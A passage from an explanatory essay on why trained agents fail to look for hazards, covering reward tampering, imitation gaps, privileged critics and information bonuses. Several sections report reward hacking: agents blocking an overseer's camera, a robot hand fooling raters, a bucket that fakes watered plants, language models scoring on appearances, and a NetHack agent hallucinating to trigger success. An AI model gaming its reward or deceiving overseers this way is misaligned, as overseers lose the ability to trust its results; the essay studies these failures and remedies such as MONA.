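However, this protects people only from things that also endanger the robot. A robot that can roll over a person's foot without damaging itself loses no future reward by doing so, so this gives it no reason to look for feet. Avoiding destruction can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the survival agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers deletion likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears.

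### Tampering with the input to the reward function

The delusion box gives an agent total control over its inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a more limited kind of interference called RF-input tampering, in which the agent leaves the reward function (RF) alone but corrupts the information that goes into it. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

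The main example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds around. The agent's reward is the number of diamonds in its latest observation of a goal area, and it can see only four squares, above it and to its right. When it steps on a certain square, a fake diamond appears somewhere in its view and stays in the same part of the view as it moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. By then it can't see any real rocks or diamonds. Adding a fifth fake removes them all and clears its view.

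Tampering is harder to define exactly. An agent that turns its head also changes what it observes, and a camera with a picture taped over it still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship between observations and task-relevant features outside the range the designer intended. By this definition, the fast robot in the logged-hazard corridor may not be tampering. If its designer expected it to drive at different speeds, it is only exploiting a badly written rule.

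In the diamond grid, the agent and the reward function receive the same observations, so the agent has some reason to keep them accurate. If it covers its lens with fake diamonds too early, it may not find its way to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues say that sharing observations "somewhat" limits the incentive to tamper. This limit lasts only while the agent needs to see to earn its reward, and a cleaning robot that can earn its reward by closing its eyes has no such need.

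If the reward function uses a separate sensor, the agent can corrupt that sensor without impairing its own perception. This removes a reason not to tamper, so the overall incentive to tamper is stronger. Giving the overseer a separate camera may therefore protect the agent's perception but make the agent more likely to tamper with the overseer's camera.

Everitt and colleagues describe a solution that works in principle. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, the designer can reward the agent only for following it exactly. In the diamond grid, this means stepping up, stepping right and stopping. The solution is of little practical use, because a designer who knows such a policy could simply program it.

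### Rewards based on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues also discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can remember doing so. If its beliefs account for this, it doesn't think there is another diamond in the goal area and earns no extra reward. The agent still needs its observations to keep those beliefs accurate.

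This works only if the agent's history contains enough information to show whether the task is complete, since a belief can't contain more than the history it summarises. An agent that learns by predicting its future observations will also keep track of the real diamonds only if it might see them again. In the grid, the agent can see them again because it starts with a clear view and can restore that view.

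The reward function also has to interpret the beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. Interpreting beliefs correctly is hard with a neural network because its internal states are unlabelled.

Finally, the agent shouldn't have a reason to change the model that produces its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no such reason if it judges future situations by its current model and plans as if it will keep using it. The result assumes a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that anticipates changes to its model may try to prevent them, including updates its designers want to make.

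### Which penalties leave no motive for ignorance

Even if all these conditions hold, a reward based on beliefs can still favor ignorance. Whether it does depends on how the penalty changes with q, the probability the agent assigns to a hazard. Suppose the corridor operator can read q directly and penalizes the robot for crossing by an amount that depends on q. Crashes still don't affect the reward, and p is again 0.1.

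| Penalty for crossing | Best average without looking | Average with looking |
|---|---|---|
| 20q | 8.00 | 9.26 |
| 20q² | 9.80 | 9.46 |
| 20 if q is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 10.00 | 9.46 |
| 20 if q is above 0.05, otherwise 0 | 4.00 | 9.46 |

The first penalty is linear in q and gives the robot no reason to stay ignorant. Looking can't improve the decision of a robot that crosses regardless of what it sees, so this case isolates the effect of the penalty. Without looking, the robot's expected penalty is 20 × 0.1 = 2. If it looks, the expected penalty is higher after an alarm and lower after a clear reading, but still averages 2, because looking doesn't change the robot's average belief. A robot that is free to take the detour after an alarm can only gain from looking. As in the earlier proof, each action's payoff is still a straight line in q, so the best available payoff is still convex.

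The second penalty, 20q², is convex. It rises faster as q increases, so looking, which spreads out the robot's belief, raises the average penalty. A robot that always crosses incurs an average penalty of 0.2 if it doesn't look and 1.8 if it does. For a more flexible robot, the extra penalty outweighs the gain from avoiding the hazards it detects, so it prefers not to look. An operator might choose such a penalty in good faith, believing that crossing at a 50% risk is more than five times as bad as crossing at 10%. A larger penalty does help in this case, and a multiplier above about 55 makes looking worthwhile again.

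A penalty that flattens out as q rises has the opposite effect. With a penalty of 20√q, looking lowers the average penalty from 6.32 to 3.71, even for a robot that crosses regardless of what it sees. The robot would give up some reward to learn things that make no difference to what it does.

With a threshold, the result depends on the robot's initial belief. At q = 0.1, a robot facing a threshold of 0.5 is already exempt from the fine, so looking can only expose it to one. The logged-hazard rule works the same way. If the threshold is 0.05, the robot starts above it and has to look before it can cross without a fine. But if only one corridor in a hundred has a hazard, the robot starts below this threshold too, and earns 10 by crossing without looking and about 9.95 by looking. A low threshold therefore makes the robot look for common hazards but not for rare ones, however harmful they are.

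The linear penalty is safe only if the robot's probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that hazards turn up in 10% of the places where it puts the risk at 10%. A robot that can lower its stated probability without evidence can lower its penalty. The operator can avoid reading the robot's beliefs by penalizing actual crashes instead. If each crash carries a penalty of F, a robot with the right probabilities expects a penalty of F × q for crossing, which is linear in q.

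However, the operator can penalize only the crashes it finds out about. If the robot can influence whether the operator finds out, it may have a motive to prevent that, even if it has no motive to blind itself.

### Whose camera the agent blocks

Trained agents have interfered with cameras in several experiments, but mostly with the overseer's cameras. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which people trained a robot hand to grasp objects by comparing short video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object, which looked to the raters like a successful grasp. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth. The hand's behavior misled the raters, but it was not a case of the agent losing sight of the object.

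Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a grid world called Camera Dropbox to study this kind of interference. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designers intend the agent to score once. An agent trained to maximise its total reward pushes one box in front of the camera and then pushes both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction, reports that ordinary training leads to this behaviour in 91.5% of cases. This camera too belongs to the overseer. The agent can locate everything without it, so it has no reason of its own to keep the view clear.

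*MONA* proposes training the agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that action will be later. Blocking the camera increases reward only several steps later, so the agent no longer gains by doing it. The reproduction found no camera-blocking with this method. But Farquhar and colleagues stress that it doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. A cleaning robot rewarded as soon as it closes its eyes would still have a reason to close them, unless the overseer disapproved strongly enough.

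Cases where agents corrupt their own view are closer to the cleaning robot example. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small garden in which an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. Plants dry out at random, and the agent waters them by walking over them. It can also step into a square with a bucket, which goes over its head and makes every plant look watered. The agent can't learn from the reward alone that the bucket is a cheat, because a sprinkler that watered every plant would produce the same reward.

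In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in a text version of this garden without training them on it. Çağatan and Zhao compared the reward, which was based on how the plants looked, with a hidden score based on how many were actually watered.

| Model | Reward from how plants looked | Score for plants really watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
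| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The gaps are consistent with three of the models spending time under the bucket, but are weak evidence that the models were trying to cheat. The prompts didn't explain the goal or the reward, so a model could have wandered into the bucket. None came near the roughly 55 points available for appearances. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on other grid worlds, but not on this one.

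The clearest case of a trained agent corrupting its own perception comes from the computer game NetHack. In *Motif* (2023), an agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives deep in a dungeon. It was rewarded for finding the Oracle and for game events that a language model rated as progress. The agent succeeded in about 30% of games but almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other creatures. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle, at which point the game's software counted the task as complete.

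A hallucinating agent can't tell which monster it is facing, so it gives up information about a threat to its life. It does this even though it can be killed, because it needs to survive only until the Oracle appears. Agents trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle never discovered the trick. With the second reward, which had seemed to encourage sensible play, the agent learned to survive long enough to use it. When the researchers reworded the language model's prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent learned to go down into the dungeon instead.

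They also tried counting success only when the agent wasn't hallucinating. Their method still performed well, though it succeeded less often. The new rule makes the reward depend on the agent seeing the game accurately, but the designers could write it only because they knew about the hallucinations.

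## Why trained policies often fail to learn to look

A robot can fail to look for hazards even when its reward function is right. In the corridor with its original payoffs and a hazard probability of 0.1, looking earns 8.36 − c, where c is the penalty for approaching slowly. The best blind plan earns 4, so the robot should look whenever c is below 4.36. Several common ways of computing or training a policy produce a robot that doesn't look when it should, and some do so no matter how small c is.

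### Planning as if the uncertainty were about to vanish

Exact planning in a POMDP takes too long for most problems, so designers use shortcuts. One of the oldest is QMDP, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995. As *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes it, the planner first solves the problem for an agent that always knows the true state. This gives each action a value in each state,

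Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ' T(s' | s, a) V(s'),

where V(s') is the most an all-seeing agent can collect from s' onwards. The real agent doesn't know s, so it averages Q(s, a) over its belief and picks the action with the highest average. QMDP thus allows for the agent's present uncertainty but assumes that all of it will disappear after one step.

In the corridor, a robot that could see everything would earn 10 when the floor is clear and 4, by taking the detour, when it isn't. QMDP therefore values the fast approach at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 and the slow approach at 9.4 − c, so it picks the fast one for any c above zero. But when the robot reaches the spot, it still can't tell whether there is a hazard. QMDP then values crossing at −1 and the detour at 4, so the robot takes the detour and earns 4 instead of the predicted 9.4.

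*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes a planner that makes the opposite assumption, that the agent will never observe anything. This planner values the fast approach at 4 and the slow one at 4 − c. The true value of each approach lies between this planner's estimate, which is never too high, and QMDP's, which is never too low, yet both planners rank the fast approach first. An agent has no reason to give up reward to look if it expects to learn everything anyway, or to learn nothing even by looking.

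*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) concludes that planners of this kind have no motivation to gain information and that they never take an action that an all-seeing agent wouldn't take. The second claim is too strong. In the tiger problem, an all-seeing agent never listens, but QMDP does. If the game ends when a door opens and there is no discounting, QMDP initially values listening at −1 + 10 = 9 and opening a door at −45. It keeps listening until it has heard three more growls from one door than from the other, which happens to be the best rule for that game. But the value it gives to listening doesn't include the information from the growls. If the agent could also wait without listening for a penalty of 0.5, QMDP would value waiting at 9.5 and the agent would wait forever. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls QMDP's assumption crude because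 it leaves out how later observations could improve later decisions.

Training can fail in the same way as QMDP planning. Any procedure that scores an action by what a fully informed agent could do next assigns no value to looking.

### Seeing without remembering

Many trained policies choose an action from the latest observation alone. Suppose the corridor robot's alarm sounds during the approach and has stopped by the time the robot must choose. A policy without memory can't tell that run from one in which the sensor found nothing, so it must act the same way in both. The slow approach then earns 4 − c, and the policy correctly learns to take the fast one. Looking is worthless to this policy, so neither a better reward nor more training will help.

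The usual remedy is frame-stacking, which gives the policy its last few observations together. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) stacks three observations in its experiments on simulated walking robots, and notes that some tasks need a longer memory. At ten observations a second, an alarm drops out of a stack of three after 0.3 seconds, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres.

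A policy also has to use its memory. In *Act, Sense, Act*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) built a controller for a humanoid robot that takes in the current image and five more from the past five seconds. In one task, the robot lifts two upturned bowls to find a cylinder under one of them. They warn of a common failure in which a policy behaves the same way whatever it observes. Such a policy may turn its camera because its demonstrators did and then ignore what the camera shows, so a robot that visibly checks for hazards may still not respond to them.

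### Copying an expert that never needs to look

Robots often learn in simulators, where the true state is available. Designers first train an expert that is given this state, then train a student that has only the robot's real sensors to copy the expert. The second step is called distillation. According to Song and colleagues, it is faster and more reliable than reinforcement learning without the true state, and it has worked well for driving and legged robots.

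In the corridor, it works badly. The expert sees every spill, so it approaches fast, crosses if the floor is clear and takes the detour if it isn't, for an average of 9.4. The student copies the fast approach and arrives with a blank reading. In its training data, the expert followed that blank reading by crossing 90% of the time and by taking the detour 10% of the time. The student learns these frequencies and crosses at random in 90% of its runs. Its average payoff is

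0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5,

and it crashes in 9% of runs. A robot that always took the detour would earn 4.

Researchers call this shortfall the imitation gap. More data can't close it, because the student already predicts the expert's choices as well as its sensors allow. The remaining prediction error is 0.47 bits per crossing decision when the probability of a hazard is 0.1, but only 0.08 bits when it is 0.01. A designer who watches this error during training therefore gets the least warning when hazards are rare.

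Nearly all the damage comes from the first action. If someone forced the student to approach slowly and it then copied the expert's choices at the spot, it would earn 8.31 − c, almost as much as the best policy. But the expert never approaches slowly, so the student never learns to. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) attribute the failure to the expert seeing the state and therefore not demonstrating the information-gathering that the student needs. Their method uses the demonstrations to infer what the expert was rewarded for, and the agent then works out for itself how to explore.

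*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives an example with a row of squares numbered from −N to N. The goal is at one end and the agent starts in the middle. The expert sees the goal and walks straight to it, while the student imitating it sees only nearby squares. If the training examples cover all positions equally, the expert moves left and right equally often when the student can't see an end, so the student learns to step at random there. With N = 10 and a view of one square, the student needs 81 steps on average to see an end, while walking in one direction would take nine. In a maze test in *IGDrivSim* (2024), a student with a limited view also failed to learn to explore from an expert that saw everything, but it quickly learned the best policy when the expert had the same limited view.

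The experiment that most resembles a hazardous situation is in *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026). In its grid world, TunnelVision, an agent crosses a field of randomly placed obstacles to a fixed goal, and touching an obstacle ends the run. The expert sees all the squares around it, but the student sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to check any other direction. Reaching the goal earns 1, a collision loses 1, and each step that doesn't bring the agent closer to the goal, including a turn, loses 0.01.

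| Training method | Student's success rate | Success rate if the student has the expert's view |
|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded expert runs | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| DAgger: copying expert advice on the student's own runs | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| COSIL: reinforcement learning plus a reward for agreeing with the expert | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| SITT: also penalizing the expert for acts the student can't copy | 0.74 | 1.00 |
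| RAIL | 1.00 | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning without an expert | 1.00 | not tested |

The missing information very likely caused the failures, since every imitation method succeeded in the last column, where the student could see what the expert saw. DAgger lets the student act and asks the expert what it would have done at each point. This teaches a student to recover from its own mistakes, but the expert still never recommends turning to look. The success rates don't show how many failed runs ended in a collision and how many ran out of time.

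RAIL trains two encoders, networks that compress the expert's and the student's observations, until both give nearly the same output for the same moment. The expert chooses its actions from this compressed version alone, so it loses any information the student couldn't have seen and has to turn to look as well. The encoders should not learn from the task reward. When Mammadov and colleagues allowed that, the expert regained access to its private information and the student's success rate fell to 0.18.

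The student also chose each action from a single observation, which included its position and last action, so a policy with very little memory can learn to look. In TunnelVision, the square the student has just checked is still in view when it decides whether to move there. Memory matters when the evidence disappears before the decision, as with the alarm that has stopped.

Other methods handicap the expert too. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) trains the expert together with the student to keep it from becoming "impossibly good". *LEAD* (2025) adapts an expert driving program by removing pedestrians and vehicles that the student's camera can't see, and by making the program drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain. Slowing down in the rain is a precaution that the student can copy. Removing unseen pedestrians makes the expert's actions predictable from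 the student's camera, but it doesn't give the expert a reason to check for them, because the expert still doesn't know that there may be something it can't see. If a corridor expert had all spills deleted from its input, it would drive up fast and cross every time, for an average of −1.

Song and colleagues find that distillation rivals reinforcement learning when the student can nearly work out the true state from its observations and the robot's movements are predictable. Distillation does worse as random disturbances to the motors increase, though training the expert with extra disturbances can help. Song and colleagues also prove a bound on the student's loss that depends on how often the student's best guess about the state would be wrong. In the corridor, that is 10% of the time after a fast approach and 1% after a slow one. The bound measures the loss as a share of the full range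 of payoffs, so a serious failure can look small. The corridor's payoffs span 110 points, so the student's 9.9-point shortfall against the expert is only 9% of the range.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same gap outside robotics, for a language model learning from a copy of itself that has access to reference material.

### Looking pays only once the policy can use it

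Reinforcement learning from the student's own sensors avoids the misleading expert, but the robot then has to learn both to approach slowly and to respond to what the sensor returns, and neither is useful without the other.

Let x be the probability that the robot crosses after a clear reading, and assume it takes the detour after an alarm. A slow approach earns 4 + 4.36x − c on average, while a fast approach followed by the detour earns 4. If c is 2, slowing down earns more only when x is above about 0.46. A robot that starts training by taking the detour almost every time loses nearly 2 on average when it slows down, so training makes it slow down less often. But it can learn to cross after a clear reading only in runs where it has slowed down. Slowing down more often lowers its reward unless it also becomes much more likely to cross after a clear reading, and that change has no effect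 if it never slows down, so its reward can stay at 4 indefinitely.

Rare hazards make this harder. When the probability of a hazard is 0.01, a robot that doesn't look should cross, and it has to learn to take the detour after an alarm. If it slows down in one run in ten, it gets an alarm about once in 1,100 runs. Until it has learned from those few alarms, slowing down is a pure loss. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) describes the general difficulty for agents that keep learning after deployment. An agent's current policy determines which outcomes it experiences, so a failure to explore also limits what it can learn later.

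Reinforcement learning can overcome the problem in a small world. In TunnelVision, the agent trained without an expert succeeded every time after 1.5 million steps of practice. Conditions were favourable, since a turn reduced the reward by at most 0.01 and obstacles were so common that turning helped in almost every run. COSIL also used reinforcement learning but never succeeded, apparently because its additional reward for agreeing with the expert discouraged turning. In a larger 3D room where the agent had to use a camera to find five boxes, reinforcement learning alone collected 78% of them and RAIL collected 98%. That difference is weaker evidence about looking, since Mammadov and colleagues attribute it to the general difficulty of learning from images.

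### A critic that sees more than the policy

Reinforcement learning often trains a second network, called a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. The robot needs the critic only during training, so the critic can use information that the robot won't have later. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, use this to teach robots to search. In their method, asymmetric advantage-weighted regression (AAWR), the policy π maximises

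E[ exp(A(s, z, a)/β) · log π(a | z) ].

Here s is the true state, or readings from extra sensors in the laboratory, and z is the information from the robot's own sensors and memory. The average is over the situations and actions in the robot's recorded experience. Without the exponential, this would be ordinary imitation, which makes every recorded action more likely. The exponential gives more weight to actions with a high advantage A, which is the reward the critic predicts after the action minus the average reward it predicts from that situation. β controls how much the weights differ.

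The policy receives only z, the only input it will have when deployed. The critic also receives s, but it estimates the return of this policy, whereas QMDP uses the return of an agent that observes s. Suppose the corridor robot already follows its sensor after a slow approach and takes the detour after a fast one. The critic then values the slow approach at 10 − c when the floor is clear and at −6.4 − c when it isn't, since the sensor misses one hazard in ten. The average is 8.36 − c, the correct value, compared with 4 for the fast approach. A privileged critic can therefore give looking its full credit, even though a privileged expert would never look.

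A critic given only z would have to learn to find a target in camera images, while the privileged critic receives the target's position. It could also converge to the wrong values. Critics usually learn each estimate from their own estimate for the next step. If z leaves out part of the state, this method in effect resamples the missing part at every step, as if a spill could jump around while the robot drove towards it. Hu and colleagues show that the resulting estimates can differ from the true values, and that this doesn't happen when the critic also receives the state.

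For rare and severe hazards, however, exponential weighting can favour the wrong action. Consider a robot that has approached fast and now takes the detour almost every time. Crossing would earn 6 more than the detour if the floor is clear and 104 less if it isn't, so on average it would earn 5 less. With β = 10, the weight on crossing is about 1.82 in the first case and almost zero in the second, or 1.64 on average. The weight on the detour is 1, so training makes crossing more likely. This happens because no weight can fall below zero, however bad the crash. With exact advantages, repeated updates would settle at crossing blind about 18% of the time, when the robot should never do so. Averaging the advantages before taking the exponential would fix this, as would setting β to 100. Hu and colleagues prove that privileged and unprivileged advantages generally lead to different policies and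 count this in favour of the privileged ones, but none of their tasks includes a rare disaster.

The AAWR experiments covered eight tasks, three simulated and five with real robot arms. In simulation, the robot had to pick up a marble that barely showed in the camera image, a block in plain view, and a cube that it first had to find using a wrist camera with a narrow view. One real arm had to grasp a sweet knowing only the sweet's starting position and the arm's own joint positions. In the other four tasks, a larger arm looked for a toy with its wrist camera. In two of these, the toy (a pineapple in one, a duck in the other) was on a three-tier bookshelf. The third added a cabinet with a drawer, and the fourth added a low shelf that no side camera could see into.

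The cube task is the best test of whether a policy can learn to look from an ordinary task reward, because the robot was rewarded only for lifting the cube. The 100 demonstrations came from a script that knew the cube's position and went straight to it, so none showed a search. A distilled student learned to move to the centre of the workspace and levelled off at 80% success, failing when the cube was in a corner outside its view. AAWR learned to scan the workspace and reached nearly 100%, with up to 900,000 steps of practice. A third method let the policy use the privileged information during training but penalized it for doing so, and the policy's performance collapsed when the information was no longer available.

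On the marble and the block, AAWR succeeded about twice as often as the same algorithm with an unprivileged critic (AWR) and about three times as often as imitation of the successful demonstrations. It picked up the sweet in 89% of trials, against 55% for AWR and 41% for imitation. The gain on the visible block shows that a privileged critic also helps with tasks that don't require looking.

In the four search tasks, the trained policy looked for the toy and then handed control to π0, a generalist policy trained on many robot manipulation tasks, to pick it up. The search score gives equal weight to getting the toy into view, approaching it and keeping it in view. Completion is the percentage of trials in which π0 grasped the toy. Each cell gives the search score followed by completion.

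| Method | Bookshelf, pineapple | Bookshelf, duck | With cabinet | With cabinet and low shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAWR | 92.4 / 44.4 | 81.3 / 44.4 | 78.2 / 40.0 | 73.2 / 50.0 |
| AWR | 79.6 / 0.0 | 62.6 / 16.7 | 52.3 / 10.0 | 33.2 / 40.0 |
| Imitation | 29.9 / 20.0 | 47.7 / 16.7 | 28.1 / 15.0 | 31.5 / 15.0 |
| π0 alone | 11.0 / 16.7 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 29.6 / 20.0 |
| π0 with commands from Gemini 2.5 | 31.4 / 27.8 | 33.2 / 16.7 | 28.2 / 15.0 | 14.8 / 10.0 |
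| Hand-written search of every hiding place | 64.2 / 44.0 | 96.0 / 22.2 | 52.8 / 45.0 | 78.2 / 30.0 |

On its own, π0 searched poorly. It scored about 10 in two of the four scenes and averaged 230 to 280 steps, close to the limit of 300. Hu and colleagues blame its lack of memory and the fact that designers usually train such policies in scenes where everything relevant is visible. Commands from Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model that could see the scene, raised the search score in two scenes and lowered it in the other two. These results suggest that a policy can be good at handling objects without learning to find them.

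AAWR's clearest advantage over the hand-written search was speed. It took 27 to 46 steps, compared with 105 to 297. The hand-written search had a higher search score in two scenes and slightly higher completion in another. The completion figures are imprecise, with standard errors of roughly 10 to 17 points for AAWR. The results in the last column depend on good demonstrations. With a larger but less skilled set, AAWR's search score fell to 54.8 and its completion to 20%.

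People who operate a robot by remote control rarely demonstrate searching well, because they would have to look through its wrist camera. Li and colleagues start from videos that people recorded with head-mounted cameras while cooking and doing other everyday tasks. Someone who opens a drawer to see what is inside has much the same limited view as the robot, so the imitation gap is smaller.

### Hidden targets and hidden hazards

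These experiments show that robots can learn to look when they can't finish the task otherwise. A robot that never finds the toy fails every run, so every run gives it a reason to search. But if only 1% of runs have a spill, a corridor robot that never looks for one still succeeds in 99 runs out of 100.

In the four search tasks, the designers also rewarded the robot directly for getting the toy into view, using an object detector to score each image. The tasks therefore tested how well a robot learns to search when it is rewarded for searching, and left open whether it would start to search without that reward. A similar reward for hazards would need a detector for each kind of hazard and enough real or staged examples to trigger it. Nearly every check would find a clear floor, so the robot would have to be rewarded for those checks too. It would also have to decide when it had looked enough,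 whereas a search for a toy ends when the robot sees the toy.

TunnelVision includes obstacles that can end a run, but they are common. If each square instead had only a 1% chance of an obstacle, a student that walked the shortest path without checking would cross nine uncertain squares and still reach the goal about 91% of the time. The success rate would then hardly distinguish it from a student that checked every square.

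Designers can make hazards more common in a simulator to give the robot more practice, but the robot then learns to act as if they were that common everywhere. With c = 2, a robot trained where one corridor in ten has a hazard should learn to approach slowly. In a building where only one in a hundred does, it would still slow down, so it would crash less often than a robot that crosses blind but earn less reward on average.

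## Rewarding an agent for gaining information

When hazards are rare, a robot trained on its ordinary reward gets little practice at looking for them. One proposal is to reward the robot for gaining information, so that it is rewarded for looking even when it finds no hazard.

The idea comes from active perception, a field that the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy set out in a 1988 paper. According to a review by Li and colleagues, Bajcsy held that perceiving includes deliberately choosing how to gather data. Aloimonos and colleagues made a similar case for controlling a camera's viewpoint, and Ballard for controlling its gaze. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) attributes the slow adoption of these ideas partly to weak computers and expensive hardware. Later planning algorithms chose the next camera position by how much it would reveal, mostly to build maps. More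 recently, researchers have used vision-language models to suggest where a robot should look. Meinert and colleagues list active sensing among ten properties they want in an agent that keeps learning.

### A reward that depends on the belief

An ordinary POMDP has no reward for knowledge itself. In 2010, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, let the reward depend on the agent's belief b instead of the true state. One of their examples is negative entropy,

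ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s),

where |S| is the number of states. This reward is zero when the agent thinks all states equally likely and highest when it is certain of one.

The corridor has two states, spill and no spill. At p = 0.1 the robot's uncertainty is 0.469 bits, so ρ is 0.531. After a slow approach, an alarm (probability 0.09) makes the robot certain and raises ρ to 1. A clear reading (probability 0.91) leaves a 1.1% chance of a spill and raises ρ to 0.913. The average ρ is 0.921, so one slow approach reduces the robot's uncertainty by 0.39 bits on average.

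Negative entropy is convex, so by the same argument as for the value of information, an observation that carries no penalty never lowers this reward on average, though a single reading can. When the noisy alarm described earlier sounds, the robot's estimate of the probability of a hazard rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and its uncertainty rises from 0.47 to 0.81 bits. A robot rewarded for certainty therefore loses reward whenever it hears this alarm, though it still expects to gain 0.10 bits by leaving the alarm on.

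Araya-López and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward is not always enough, because designers sometimes separate gathering information from acting on it. In surveillance, for example, nobody knows in advance what will turn up or how to respond. This is their reply to the objection that information is only ever a means to an end.

### How large the bonus has to be

Suppose the operator keeps the corridor's usual payoffs and adds w points for each bit of information the robot gains about the spill before reaching the spot. As before, approaching slowly lowers the payoff by 2.

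| Probability of a hazard | Value of looking, in points | Information from looking, in bits | Smallest w that makes the robot slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.069 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 4.36 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 | 2.6 |

The bonus is largest where the robot is most unsure, whether or not looking would change what it does. At w = 15 and p = 0.5, the robot earns about 11 points for looking, although it will take the detour whatever it sees. Raising the crash penalty from 100 to about 218 would also make the robot slow down at p = 0.01, without rewarding looks that don't affect its choice. The bonus has one advantage in training, because the robot earns it in every run and doesn't have to wait for a rare crash.

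The operator also has to specify what the information should be about, or the robot will read door signs instead of checking the floor, as in the earlier camera example. Limiting the bonus to information about the hazard fixes this, but the robot then earns nothing for noticing dangers the designer hasn't listed.

The bonus's effect also depends on when it stops. If it covers everything the robot knows by the end of the trip, the robot can also earn it by driving onto the spot. At p = 0.01, a robot that crosses blind then learns as much as one that slows down and follows its sensor, so no value of w makes the robot slow down. At p = 0.1, a robot whose sensor is switched off should take the detour, which earns 4. But crossing earns −1 plus 0.469w, so if w is above about 10.7, the robot crosses to find out whether there is a spill.

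If an operator rewards gains in knowledge without penalizing losses, an agent can also earn more by losing knowledge and regaining it. A robot that could erase its clear reading and look again would earn the bonus twice. In the repeated tiger game, the agent becomes uncertain again each time it opens a door, so it can keep earning reward for finding the tiger. Subtracting any increase in entropy from the bonus prevents this, because the total then depends only on the agent's first and last beliefs.

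### Surprise and the dark room

Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats perception and action as ways of keeping surprise low. The less probable an observation is under the agent's model, the more surprising it is. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise that is easier to compute than surprise itself.

An agent that only avoided surprise would seem to do best in a dark, silent room where nothing happens. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Thornton argues that an agent working from raw sensory data should block out its senses altogether, or go to the least stimulating place and stay there. Either choice would leave the agent unable to detect hazards.

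Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its surroundings. An animal that evolved to expect a rich environment finds a dark room surprising and leaves, while a cave animal stays. Thornton suspects that this makes the theory true by definition, and Clark finds it a little too accommodating.

Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay, the same kind of explanation would fit any behaviour. Hunger doesn't explain why they leave either, because an agent lying in the dark can predict its growing hunger.

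*Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, answers that agents make optimistic predictions, such as having enough blood sugar during a famine, and act to make them come true. But *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, by Sun and Firestone, points out that what counts as optimistic depends on what the agent wants. That answer therefore brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. It also implies that people who predict they will drink too much should feel driven to do so.

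Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that an agent that wants little surprise over the long run has to learn about its surroundings, so it leaves the room to explore. Sun and Firestone object that this doesn't specify how long the long run is. There is also a mathematical difficulty. Three of Seth's coauthors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the natural way to extend free energy into the future discourages exploration. Whether the agent explores therefore depends on which formula one chooses.

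An engineer can choose the formula, so the dispute matters less for robots than for brains. The usual choice is expected free energy, which Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, write for a plan π as

G(π) = −E[ln P(o | C)] − E[D(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))].

Here P(o | C) is high for observations the agent prefers, and D measures how far an observation would move the agent's beliefs Q about the state. The agent picks the plan with the lowest G, so it seeks both preferred and informative observations.

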